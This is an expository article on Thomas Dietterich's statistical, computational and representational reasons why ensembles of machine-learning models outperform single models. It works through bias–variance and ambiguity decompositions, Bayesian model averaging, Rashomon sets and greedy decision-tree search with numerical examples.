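# Dietterich's three reasons why ensembles work, and how they relate to bias and variance

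## What are ensembles, bias and variance, and what did Dietterich claim?

Ensemble learning methods, such as random forests and boosted trees, train many machine-learning models on one problem and combine their predictions. The combination usually predicts better than the individual models, though the gain varies widely. In *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (1995), Dietterich and Kong trained decision trees to recognize letters of the alphabet. A single tree misclassified 20 percent of 4,000 test cases, while a vote of 200 trees misclassified 0.4 percent. On a part-of-speech task, the same kind of vote cut the error only from 8.3 to 7.7 percent.

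Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later gave three reasons for such gains, in texts published in 1997, 2000 and 2002. First, there may be too little training data to identify one good model. Second, the training procedure may get stuck before it reaches the best model. Third, the truth may be something that no single model of the chosen kind can express. In the 2002 text he linked these reasons to two statistical quantities, variance and bias, but his link between the third reason and bias is hard to reconcile with a simple theorem about averages.

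### Learning as a search

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives training examples, each pairing a list of features x with a correct answer y, and outputs a function that predicts y for new values of x. The examples come from an unknown true function f, usually with some noise. A hypothesis h is any function the algorithm could output as its guess at f, and the hypothesis space H is the set of all such functions. Training is a search through H for a hypothesis that fits the examples.

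In the handbook chapter *Ensemble Learning*, Dietterich (2002) uses the pronunciation of the letter K in English as a small example. His six training words are "desk", "think" and "hook", where the K is pronounced, and "back", "quack" and "knave", where it is silent (he credits the sound at the end of "back" to the C). The features are the two letters before the K and the two after it. His hypothesis is a decision tree, a flowchart of tests on single features that ends in a prediction. The tree first tests whether the letter just before the K is a C. If it is, the K is silent. If not, the K is silent when the letter just after it is an N and pronounced otherwise.

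That tree gets all six words right. So does a different tree that first tests whether the letter two places before the K is an A, which is true only of "back" and "quack" among the six. But this second tree gets the new words "ask" and "neck" wrong. The six words give no reason to prefer one tree over the other, and the hypothesis space contains many more trees that fit them equally well.

Algorithms that grow decision trees use greedy search. They pick the test that looks best at the top, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat the process within each group, without revising earlier choices or comparing whole trees. Dietterich and Kong noted that adding or removing a single training example can change which test the algorithm picks first, and that every later split may then change as well. This instability makes trees well suited to ensembles.

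### Votes and averages

An ensemble is a set of learned hypotheses, called its members, together with a rule for combining their predictions. The usual rule is to average numerical predictions and to vote on classes, with the class picked by the most members winning. Votes can also be weighted. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, a weighted vote of B members is H(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_B·h_B(x), and the sign of H(x) gives the predicted class.

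Copies of a single hypothesis would add nothing, so ensemble methods differ mostly in how they make the members disagree. Leo Breiman's bagging (1996), short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each member on m examples drawn at random with replacement from the m in the training data, so some examples appear several times and about 37 percent not at all. His random forests (2001) are bagged decision trees in which each split can use only a fresh random subset of the features. Boosting trains the members in sequence. In AdaBoost, the version that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1996, each new member trains with extra weight on the examples that the previous one got wrong, and the votes of more accurate members count for more.

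Dietterich used an ensemble of 21 members to show why voting helps, in 1997 and again in 2000. Each member is wrong on 30 percent of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when 11 or more members are wrong on the same case. The chance of exactly k errors is C(21, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7²¹⁻ᵏ, where C(21, k) counts the ways to pick k members out of 21. Adding this up from k = 11 to k = 21 gives 0.026, so the majority is wrong on about 2.6 percent of cases. If each member were wrong more than half the time, the majority would be wrong more often than any single member.

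The independence assumption fails in practice. Suppose that 20 percent of cases are hard and each member is wrong on 70 percent of them, while the other 80 percent are easy and each member is wrong on 20 percent of them. Each member still errs on 30 percent of cases overall (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). But the vote is now wrong on nearly all the hard cases, and its error rate is just under 0.20, more than seven times what it would be with full independence. *Ensembles of Classifiers*, an encyclopedia chapter, notes that independence is often hard to find in real problems. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) traces the dependence in forests to two sources: the trees reuse the same training observations, and they tend to split the feature space in similar places. Together these set a strict lower limit on the covariance between trees, which adding more trees cannot reduce.

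### Splitting error into bias and variance

When an ensemble's members err together, how much voting helps depends on what their errors consist of. Statisticians use "bias" for one kind of error, and that is the sense meant here. "Statistical bias" is the safer term, because in machine learning "bias" can also mean any reason, beyond fit to the data, that an algorithm has for preferring one hypothesis to another. Dietterich and Kong trace that usage to Tom Mitchell in 1980.

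Dietterich and Kong define statistical bias and variance by imagining that an algorithm is trained on endlessly many training sets of the same size, with its prediction at one point x recorded each time. The average of these predictions, written h̄, removes the effect of chance. Statistical bias is the difference between h̄ and the true value f at that point, and variance is the average squared difference between a single prediction h and h̄. Predictions vary because of which examples are in the training set, the noise in their answers, and any random choices inside the algorithm, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Their example of bias is an algorithm that fits straight lines to a sine wave. However many training sets are drawn, the average line still misses the bumps.

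When squared error is the measure, bias and variance account for everything except noise. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), brought this result into machine learning. The derivation rests on a device that students meet as the "augmentation trick" in the University of Edinburgh's *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a set of course notes: add and subtract the same quantity, then expand the square. Let a new answer be y = f + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², and let E stand for the average over training sets, random choices and noise. Then

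y − h = ε + (f − h)

E[(y − h)²] = σ² + E[(f − h)²]

The cross term, 2·E[ε(f − h)], drops out because the noise in a new answer averages zero and has nothing to do with what the algorithm learned earlier. Now add and subtract the average prediction h̄:

f − h = (f − h̄) + (h̄ − h)

E[(f − h)²] = (f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²]

The cross term vanishes again, this time because f − h̄ is a fixed number and h̄ − h averages zero by the definition of h̄. Putting the two steps together:

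**E[(y − h)²] = σ² + (f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²]**

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared statistical bias and variance. Suppose the true value at some point is 10, and the algorithm predicts 7, 9 or 11 with equal probability, depending on the training set. The average prediction is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Leaving noise aside, the expected squared error is therefore about 3.67, which matches the average of the three squared errors, (9 + 1 + 1)/3. Averaging all three predictions would always give 9, which would remove the variance and leave a squared error of 1.

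### What an average of similar members gains

Nobody has an endless supply of fresh training sets, so the members of a real ensemble come from the same data and resemble each other. Suppose B members each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which means B terms of s² and B(B − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by B² gives the variance of the average:

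**r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B**

With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and B = 50, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/50 = 0.314. If the 50 members were independent, it would be 0.02. Adding another 50 correlated members would lower the variance only from 0.314 to 0.307, and no number of them would bring it below 0.3.

So the correlation between models matters far more than the number of models. According to *Random Forests*, a chapter of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the correlation between bagged trees is typically 0.05 or lower. At 0.05, the average of fifty trees would have a variance of 0.069. Bagging gains nothing, however, when the "model" is just the sample mean. Resampling roughly doubles the variance of each mean, and two bootstrap means have a correlation of about one half, so averaging many of them only brings the variance back to its original level.

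The correlation r is taken over many redraws of the whole training set, with two members trained on each draw. It doesn't measure how alike the trees in one finished forest look. Once the training set is fixed, bagged members differ only through separate random choices, and their covariance is zero. The first term, r·s², is therefore the sampling variance, which comes from which training set was drawn. The rest of a single member's variance, (1 − r)·s², is the within-sample variance. It comes from the algorithm's own randomness, and averaging shrinks it in proportion to 1/B. Breiman used random subsets of features to try to move variance from the first part into the second.

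### Three reasons in three texts

These formulas take the members as given. They don't show why a learning algorithm would be able to produce accurate members that still disagree, or why one can't simply find a single hypothesis as good as the vote. Dietterich raised both questions in a 1997 survey of machine-learning research for *AI Magazine* and answered them with three causes. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, a workshop paper from 2000, gave the causes the names still used today, which are statistical, computational and representational. The 2002 chapter recasts them as three problems of algorithms that output only one hypothesis, which ensembles can "partly" overcome.

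The statistical reason is that when the hypothesis space is large and the training set is small, many hypotheses look equally accurate, as the two K trees do. In 1997 Dietterich described this as having too little information to choose among them, and in 2000 he added that a vote lowers the risk of choosing badly. In 2002 he wrote that an algorithm with this problem has high variance.

The computational reason concerns the search for a hypothesis. Finding the smallest decision tree that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Practical algorithms instead search step by step and can stop at a local optimum, a hypothesis that no small change improves. Runs that start from different points stop at different hypotheses, and in all three texts Dietterich said that combining them can make up for the imperfect search. In 2002 he labelled this problem more tentatively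 than the other two, writing that people "sometimes" describe it as "computational variance".

The representational reason is that the true function f may lie outside the hypothesis space H, while a weighted combination of hypotheses from H may also lie outside H and be closer to f. Dietterich's example, in both 1997 and 2000, is a diagonal border between two classes. Each split in a tree tests one feature, so a tree can draw the border only as a staircase, but a vote among several trees produces a finer staircase. One objection is that a big enough tree can approximate any border, so H leaves nothing out. Dietterich replied in 2000 that, with limited data, the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a hypothesis that fits. The relevant space is therefore the effective hypothesis space, which contains only the functions the algorithm can reach from a given training set. In 2002 he linked this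 reason to bias.

Dietterich does not use bias and variance to explain the three reasons in 1997 or 2000. He connects the reasons to bias and variance in three sentences of his 2002 chapter, and concludes that ensembles can reduce both. He adds that experimental measurements have confirmed this, but cites none beside the claim.

Dietterich did not think that every ensemble addressed all three problems. In 2000 he wrote that bagging and randomized trees mainly address the statistical problem and, to a lesser extent, the computational one, but do not directly attack the representational problem. He thought AdaBoost attacked that problem directly, because it builds each tree to correct the errors of the current vote. In his 2002 chapter he made the same distinction, between members built independently and members built in coordination. The staircase example does not fit this division well, because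 it combines three trees by plain majority vote, without boosting.

Dietterich's example for the representational reason is odder still because he had already found that most of the error of decision trees on this kind of diagonal border was variance. In 1995, he and Kong trained trees on 200 training sets of 200 examples each. They counted a test point as a bias error if more than half of the trees misclassified it, and defined variance as the rest of the average error. (This definition is for classes rather than squared error, but it follows the same idea.) The trees averaged 821 errors on 22,801 test points, of which 177 were bias and 644 variance. They were equally likely to split on either feature, and their stair-steps cancelled out across training sets.

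On a harder, six-class problem in the same report, a single tree had a bias of 1,788 errors and a variance of 1,046. Bagging cut the variance to 581 but raised the bias to 2,067. A vote of trees with randomly chosen splits barely changed the bias, at 1,772. Error-correcting output coding, which turns a many-class problem into a series of two-class problems and decodes the answers into a class, did lower the bias, to 1,669. Kong and Dietterich (1995) put that finding in the title of their paper, *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*. These results come from artificial problems and a single tree algorithm, so they cannot settle much. Still, by 1995 Dietterich had evidence that some way of combining hypotheses reduces bias, though that evidence did not come from simple votes over resampled or randomized trees.

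Theory supports the same conclusion. Bagged trees all come from the same random procedure, so their average has the same expected prediction as any one of them, and therefore the same bias. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* concludes in *Random Forests* that "the only hope of improvement is through variance reduction", and UBC Statistics' *Lecture 16* gives the same algebra. Yet a vote of three staircase boundaries follows the diagonal more closely than any one of them does, and Dietterich's explanation, that the vote can express what its members cannot, seems to describe a reduction in bias. Either the improvement in that picture is not a reduction in bias, or "bias" means different things in the theorem and the 2002 chapter.

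## Why does voting help when many hypotheses fit the data equally well?

The link between the statistical reason and variance has caused the fewest problems of those Dietterich drew in 2002. It is also the easiest to check, because an example small enough to calculate exactly can show the whole mechanism.

Dietterich's 1997 survey, *Machine Learning Research*, describes how each training example rules out, or at least makes less plausible, every hypothesis in H that gets it wrong. With two classes, an ideal example eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses. After m ideal examples, about |H|/2ᵐ hypotheses are left, so a learner needs about log₂|H| examples to get down to one, or about 10 for a thousand hypotheses and 20 for a million.

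Real examples eliminate far fewer hypotheses. A hypothesis that is wrong on 5 percent of cases still fits a random example 95 percent of the time. Seven examples leave about 70 percent of such hypotheses, and it takes about 90 to remove 99 percent of them. Until then, the learner has to choose among the remaining hypotheses, as it did with the two K trees.

### A thousand features and seven examples

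Suppose each case has 1,000 yes/no features, all independent fair coin flips, and the label equals one of them. The learner knows this but not which feature it is, so the hypothesis space contains 1,000 hypotheses, one per feature. A wrong feature matches the label on a single example half the time, and on all seven training examples with probability 1/128. About 8 of the 999 wrong features therefore match the whole training set. Together with the right feature, that leaves about nine hypotheses that the learner cannot tell apart using the training data.

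A learner that picks one of the surviving hypotheses at random chooses the right feature one time in nine. Otherwise, its predictions are no better than chance. Its average accuracy on new cases is 1/9 + (8/9) · ½ = 5/9, or about 56 percent.

If all nine features vote, the majority is right whenever at least four of the eight wrong features match the label, because the right feature always votes correctly. The chance of that is 163/256, or about 64 percent. Each wrong feature is still uninformative, but their votes tend to cancel. They split four against four in 27 percent of cases, and the right feature then decides the outcome.

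The same calculation for other training-set sizes gives:

| Training examples | Wrong features left (about) | One survivor at random | Vote of all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52% | 57% |
| 7 | 8 | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

With five examples, the right feature has only one vote among 32, and voting adds only 5 points. With ten, one wrong feature is left. The two features either agree or tie, and a coin flip settles ties, so the vote does no better than picking one of them at random. The number of surviving features varies between training sets, though, and averaged over that variation the vote keeps a small lead, 84 percent against 82. By twenty examples, the right feature is almost always the only one left, so voting has almost no effect. Voting helps most when the data have removed most of the wrong hypotheses but not all of them.

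### What disagreement is worth

The cancelling of votes has a general form when the ensemble averages numbers and squared error is the measure. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for weighted averages, and Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, gave a shorter proof with the augmentation trick. Take members h₁ to h_B with weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to one. Let A be their weighted average and f the true value. For each member,

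f − hᵢ = (f − A) + (A − hᵢ)

Square both sides and average over the members:

Σwᵢ(f − hᵢ)² = (f − A)² + Σwᵢ(A − hᵢ)²

The cross term, 2(f − A) · Σwᵢ(A − hᵢ), vanishes because A is the average of the hᵢ. Rearranging gives

**(f − A)² = Σwᵢ(f − hᵢ)² − Σwᵢ(hᵢ − A)²**

The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby called the subtracted term the ambiguity. Unlike the bias–variance formula, this one applies to a single trained ensemble and a single example. It holds no matter how the members were produced.

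In the feature example, with "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the nine survivors have an average squared error of 4/9, since one is always right and the other eight are wrong half the time. Any two of them disagree on half of all cases, which makes the ambiguity 2/9. Averaging the nine predictions therefore gives a squared error of 4/9 − 2/9 = 2/9, half the survivors' average error.

Splitting these figures into bias and variance tests Dietterich's 2002 claim. Take a case whose label is 1. Over many training sets, the random pick and the average of the nine both predict 5/9 on average, so both have a squared bias of (4/9)², or 16/81. The variance of the random pick is 20/81, and that of the average is 2/81. The gain therefore comes entirely from lower variance, as Dietterich claimed. Averaging removes the within-sample variance, which comes from the algorithm's arbitrary choice among the surviving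 hypotheses. The squared bias remains even though the truth lies inside the hypothesis space, because seven examples are too few to find it.

The ambiguity is never negative, so an average can't do worse than its members do on average, but it can easily do worse than the best of them. One of the nine features is right on every case, while the vote is right on only 64 percent. Brown and colleagues argue that averaging is justified because nobody has a criterion for identifying the best member in advance, so the alternative is to pick one at random. A learner choosing among hypotheses that fit the data equally well is in the same position. This argument is weaker if there are enough spare examples to tell which members are better.

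More disagreement is not always better either. Brown and colleagues point out that members' average error tends to rise as they spread out. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make five neural networks disagree by hiding different examples from each while they learned a square wave from 200 examples. Hiding 40 examples from each network gave about the same ensemble error as hiding none. In other set-ups, they reported, the curve of ensemble error against the number of hidden examples could take almost any shape. A more dependable use of their formula is to estimate the ambiguity on unlabeled cases, which is possible because the ambiguity doesn't depend on the correct answers. When they labeled the new cases on which the networks disagreed most, the ensemble learned faster than it did from random cases.

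### Bayesian voting

In the feature example equal votes are the right choice, because the survivors fit equally well and the learner had no earlier reason to prefer any of them. When some hypotheses fit better than others, probability theory supplies the weights. In Bayesian voting, also known as Bayesian model averaging, every hypothesis in H votes with a weight equal to its probability given the training set S:

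P(h | S) ∝ P(S | h) · P(h)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing any data, and P(S | h) is the probability of seeing these training examples if h is true. In 2000 Dietterich presented this as the optimal vote, provided that the truth comes from H with the probabilities in the prior. The feature example meets that condition, and the vote of nine is the Bayesian vote, so no learner could do better than 64 percent from those seven examples.

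Dietterich also noted that when the training set is large, one hypothesis typically gets nearly all the weight, and the ensemble "effectively shrinks" to that one. He thought Bayesian voting mainly addressed the statistical problem and did little about the other two. He added that people often choose H and the prior for convenience, even though they know both are inadequate, and that other ensembles may do better in such cases.

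The shrinking can happen quickly. In a common noise model, each label is wrong with probability ε, so a hypothesis that gets r of n examples right has likelihood (1 − ε)ʳ · εⁿ⁻ʳ. At ε = 0.05, every additional mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by 19. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, estimate ε separately for each model and find that, on 100 examples, a model with 95 right answers receives 17 times the weight of a model with 94.

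### Is a Bayesian vote an ensemble at all?

Such lopsided weights make sense if one of the hypotheses is true and the only question is which. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, constructed a case where none is true. Points in the plane belong to class "o" if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and the three hypotheses are the circles. An equal vote of the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to the circle that happens to fit slightly better, so it gets worse as the training set grows. Minka remarked that, given enough data, this would happen even with error rates of 20 and 19.99 percent. He called the method "soft model selection" because its weights reflect only uncertainty about which single hypothesis produced the data.

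Minka was explaining a puzzling result from Pedro Domingos, who tested in *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997) whether bagging succeeds because it approximates a Bayesian vote. Domingos used 26 databases and a decision-tree learner that converts its trees into sets of rules. If the Bayesian account were right, replacing bagging's equal votes with Bayesian weights should have improved the results, but it made them worse on a large majority of databases, whether he combined 10, 25, 50 or 100 models.

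He then tried to save the account by testing whether equal voting works because the models that fit their own training sample best are overfitted, and so deserve less weight than the Bayesian formula gives them. If so, models with lower error on their own sample should have higher error on the examples left out of it. The reverse held in 22 of the 26 databases.

Domingos's own explanation was that the learner prefers simple models too strongly and that bagging counteracts this. To test it, he labeled a large set of artificial cases with the bagged vote and trained one new rule set on them. The new rule set beat the original in all but four of the databases where bagging had helped. On average it kept about 60 percent of bagging's gain, and it was typically two to six times as complex as the original.

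Both experiments are weaker evidence against the statistical reason than they may seem. The weighting test treats the bagged models as an arbitrary list, but resampling already tends to produce well-supported models more often than poorly supported ones, roughly as if it drew them according to their probability. If so, equal votes are about right, and adding Bayesian weights counts the same evidence twice. The extracted rule set came from the same kind of hypothesis space as the original, so a better hypothesis was available and the learner failed to find it with the data it had. The cause could be too strong a preference for simplicity, as Domingos thought, or too little data.

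In another 1997 paper, *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos found that Bayesian weights often gave only one model any influence, even when the models' accuracies were close. He concluded that combining rule sets works mainly by reducing variance, which a vote can't do when only one model influences it. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (2000), he again found that Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error than bagging, which he attributed to overfitting.

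Minka replied that the only flaw in Bayesian averaging was the belief that it combines models. He proposed keeping the Bayesian formula but making each hypothesis a combination of models. On the circles, this version converges to the equal vote. Monteith and colleagues tested it on 50 data sets. They formed 59,049 weighted combinations of ten bagged trees and used the Bayesian formula to weight each combination's vote. Average accuracy was 83.9 percent, compared with 83.6 for boosting, 82.8 for bagging, 82.4 for a single tree and 81.6 for ordinary Bayesian averaging.

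They inferred that ensembles work because they can represent a richer set of functions, and that allowing for uncertainty about the right model matters little. Their results support a weaker claim. The lead over boosting is too small to mean much. Two of the 50 data sets account for about 70 percent of the gap between bagging and ordinary Bayesian averaging. On one of the two, a set of yeast proteins, Bayesian averaging got 31 percent right and bagging got 60. On most of the other data sets, the two methods nearly tie. On a problem they built so that one part of a small network matched the truth exactly, Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.006 and bagging had 0.071.

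So Bayesian voting is a good model of the statistical reason on its own, where one of the hypotheses is true but the data can't yet identify it. In practice, ensembles usually combine hypotheses that are all somewhat wrong, and weighting that concentrates on one of them discards useful information from the others. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) therefore compares Bayesian averaging with a separate method, Bayesian stacking, which fits the combination weights directly.

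### How many near-equal models real data leave

Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that many models often fit a real training set about equally well, which is the problem Dietterich's statistical reason addresses. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses describe the same crime in incompatible but believable ways. The Rashomon set now means all the models in a hypothesis space whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best one's, and predictive multiplicity means that those models give different answers for the same case. According to the theoretical work that *VAR* (2025) reviews, noisy data produce large Rashomon sets, and finite data make some multiplicity inevitable.

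For small decision trees, software can now list the full set of near-optimal trees. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) works with a set of roughly 2 million. But the number of trees exaggerates the number of real alternatives. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, collected 5,497 near-optimal trees from data on home-equity credit applications, and these produced only 347 distinct sets of predictions on the test cases. In a vote, the other 5,150 trees would only have added weight to sets of predictions that were already included.

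Edelhertz and colleagues came close to testing Dietterich's statistical reason literally, since their ensemble is a vote over all the hypotheses that fit almost equally well. They removed duplicates, grouped the remaining trees into 50 clusters, and let the clusters vote. They measured instability, which is how often a prediction changes when some training examples are removed. On the credit data, the vote cut average instability from 0.041 to 0.005. Subbagging, which trains each member on a random part of the data (here half), did equally well.

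On artificial data with few examples near the class border, designed so that many models would fit about equally well, average instability fell from 0.275 to 0.080 with the near-optimal trees and to 0.033 with subbagging. Voting over near-optimal trees was not clearly better on any data set tested. These results measure consistency, though, and a consistent vote can still be wrong.

How much such a vote could improve accuracy depends on how often the models disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies data that Catalan prisons use to predict whether a released person will return. Its 78 scoring rules were nearly equal in quality but weighted the individual features very differently. Even so, two rules drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 gave the same label to nearly 70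 percent. Most disagreements were about people close to the dividing line.

The decomposition and these percentages give a rough estimate of how much averaging could reduce the error. For yes/no predictions coded as 0 and 1, Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity is about half the rate at which two random members differ. (*Data as a Lever* (2025) and other work on multiplicity use "ambiguity" for the share of cases on which any two near-optimal models conflict, about 30 percent here.) Two random features from the worked example's nine differ on half of all cases, and two random Catalan rules differ on 9 percent. Averaging the 78 predictions would lower the squared error by about 0.045. Scoring rules of this kind erred on about 35 percent of the test cases, so averaging would remove roughly an eighth of the error, compared with half in the worked example. The gain is smaller because the rules share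 most of their mistakes, which voting cannot correct.

Singh and Castillo also found that giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules assigned produced higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) than the voting ensemble did. Most released people do not reoffend, and the policy uses that fact where the rules disagree.

Other recent studies also found gains that vary from case to case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares single models with ensembles of two, five and ten. Predictions became more consistent as the ensembles grew. Accuracy improved quickly on many cases, but errors barely changed on others. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tried to remove the causes of disagreement among good models, for instance by correcting training cases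 whose labels none of those models could predict. Their methods reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive.

For most kinds of model, nobody can list every near-optimal model, so researchers train many and keep the good ones. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) does this for forecasting, keeping every model within 5 percent of the best validation score. With large neural networks, changing the random seed alone can produce several equally good candidates. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls such a collection an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only the near-optimal models that a particular training procedure finds.

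## Can voting make up for a search that finds only local optima?

The learner in the thousand-feature problem could check every hypothesis in its space, so it lacked only data. Dietterich's computational reason concerns a different failure, where the algorithm does not find the best hypothesis even though there is enough data to identify it.

### Why algorithms settle for a greedy search

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Rivest proved that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with only three nodes can fit every training example. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can quickly solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. Dietterich based the computational reason on these two results.

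Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. With 50 yes/no features, there are about 120,000 ways to arrange the tests in a full tree of depth two, about 640 billion at depth three, and more than 10²⁵ at depth four.

Greedy algorithms avoid this explosion by fixing one test at a time. They usually choose the test that most reduces the impurity of the groups. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − p₀² − p₁², where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two classes in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group. When a group reaches the depth limit or contains only one class, the algorithm stops splitting it and makes it a leaf that predicts the majority class. Growing a depth-four tree on 50 features this way requires scoring at most 716 tests.

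Choosing splits greedily saves computation, but one wrong split is likely to spoil those below it, as Dietterich noted in 2000. The resulting tree may still fit the data, but it can be arbitrarily larger than the best tree, according to a 1974 proof cited in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024).

Greedy search tends to choose different splits from those in good trees near the root, where a bad split affects the most examples. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) lists sets of near-optimal trees and measures what share of their splits a greedy algorithm would also have chosen. That share generally rises toward the leaves.

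### A random choice among the twenty best splits

A greedy tree algorithm produces the same tree each time it runs on the same data, so an ensemble of trees needs some source of variation. Neural networks already vary because their training starts from random weights. Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, tested a crude way to make trees vary. He modified C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, to pick at random from the 20 best splits at every node. Each threshold on a numerical feature counted as a separate split, so all 20 could involve the same feature. He grew 200 trees this way for each of 33 benchmark tasks and gave each tree an equal vote.

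The vote was significantly more accurate than a single ordinary C4.5 tree on 14 tasks and significantly worse on none. On the other 19 he found no significant difference. The error rates on four of the tasks show how widely the gain varied:

| Task | One C4.5 tree | 200 bagged trees | 200 randomized trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 12.3% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Chess endgames (king and rook against king) | 18.9% | 14.6% | 13.1% |
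| Sonar echoes | 31.7% | 27.9% | 19.7% |
| Hearing disorders | 22.1% | 18.1% | 23.9% |

Dietterich warned that his significance test finds differences too readily, and he used the test data to decide whether to prune each set of trees. The true number of wins may be a little below 14, though neither problem could plausibly produce a score of 14 to 0. In 1995 he and Kong had found that 200 randomized trees recognized all 4,000 test letters without error. He reported that he could not reproduce that result, and he never found out why.

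The experiment shows that randomizing the search helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from correcting the search. When several of the 20 best splits score almost equally, the data may not be enough to determine which is right. Choosing among them at random then samples from the trees that fit well, and voting helps for the statistical reason.

Considering what happens with plentiful data helps separate the statistical reason from the computational one. Randomized trees clearly beat bagged trees on five tasks, all with many training examples outside the most common class. Dietterich's explanation was that bootstrap samples of a very large training set all lead C4.5 to the same tree, so bagging has no effect, while randomized trees continue to differ. But he thought that with unlimited data, a single ordinary C4.5 tree would probably beat the whole randomized ensemble. That prediction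 fits poorly with the computational reason, which should matter most when there is enough data to remove the statistical problem.

Restarting neural networks gave a similarly modest result in an early comparison by Parmanto, Munro and Doyle, which Dietterich described in 1997. On one artificial and two medical data sets, ensembles of networks that differed only in their starting weights did worse than bagging and worse than ensembles that left out a different tenth of the data for each network. Changing only the starting weights varies the search but not the data, so it is the most direct of the three tests of the computational reason.

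### Ample data and a misleading feature

A small example shows when voting can repair a bad search. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A third feature, x₃, agrees with the label 60 percent of the time, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. The learner has 10,000 examples and may build trees with two levels of tests.

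The impurity at the root is 0.5. Splitting on x₁ or x₂ doesn't lower it, because both labels are still equally likely on each side. Splitting on x₃ lowers it to 0.48, so the greedy algorithm picks x₃. On either side of that split, x₁ and x₂ are again useless on their own, so every leaf predicts that the label equals x₃, and the tree is wrong in 40 percent of cases. An exhaustive search over two-level trees finds the one that tests x₁ and then x₂, which is never wrong.

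Drawing fresh training sets doesn't help the greedy learner. With 10,000 examples, the observed agreement with the label stays within a point or so of 60 percent for x₃ and 50 percent for x₁ and x₂, so the learner puts x₃ at the root for every training set and every bootstrap sample. Whether a tree tests x₁ or x₂ below the root is random, so the trees differ in structure, but their predictions are identical. A vote of a thousand of them is still wrong on 40 percent of cases.

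Randomizing the choice of split changes the outcome, and the effect depends on where the randomness enters. Suppose a tree picks its first test at random from the three features and then continues greedily. Two times in three it starts with x₁ or x₂, the greedy step then finds the other, and the tree makes no errors. Otherwise it starts with x₃ and errs on 40 percent of cases. Each tree therefore has at least a two-in-three chance of being right on any given case, so the vote of many such trees is almost certain to be right.

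Now let the second test be random as well. On the cases where x₃ is misleading, a tree is right only if it starts with x₁ or x₂ and then happens to pick the partner, which has a chance of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The majority is wrong on all of those cases, and the vote errs more often than a single randomized tree does:

| How the tree chooses its tests | Error of one tree | Error of a large vote | Squared bias | Variance |
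|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy at both levels | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Random at both levels | 27% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Random at the root, greedy below | 13% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Exhaustive search | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns treat the predictions as the numbers 0 and 1, average over all cases, and add up to the error of one tree. They also show what "computational variance", the name that Dietterich passed on in 2002, leaves out. With this much data, the training set hardly matters, and only the random choices inside the algorithm make one run differ from another. Write h̄ for the average prediction over all such runs. Averaging B independent runs then gives an expected squared error of

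**(f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²]/B**

Only the second term shrinks as B grows. It contains the part of the search error that differs from run to run, which behaves as variance. The first term contains the part that all runs share, which behaves as statistical bias even though the true function lies inside the hypothesis space. In the first row of the table, the computational problem is entirely bias.

An ensemble of randomized trees can have less bias than an ordinary greedy tree, even though averaging leaves bias unchanged. In the table, randomizing the root lowers the squared bias from 0.40 to 0.04 before any averaging, because it changes the procedure that produces each member. Random forests can reduce bias in the same way, since the misleading feature is unavailable at some of their splits. But randomness can also make members worse, as Dietterich feared, and if too few runs avoid the trap,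 the vote matches the runs that don't.

### Do more data or deeper trees cure greedy search?

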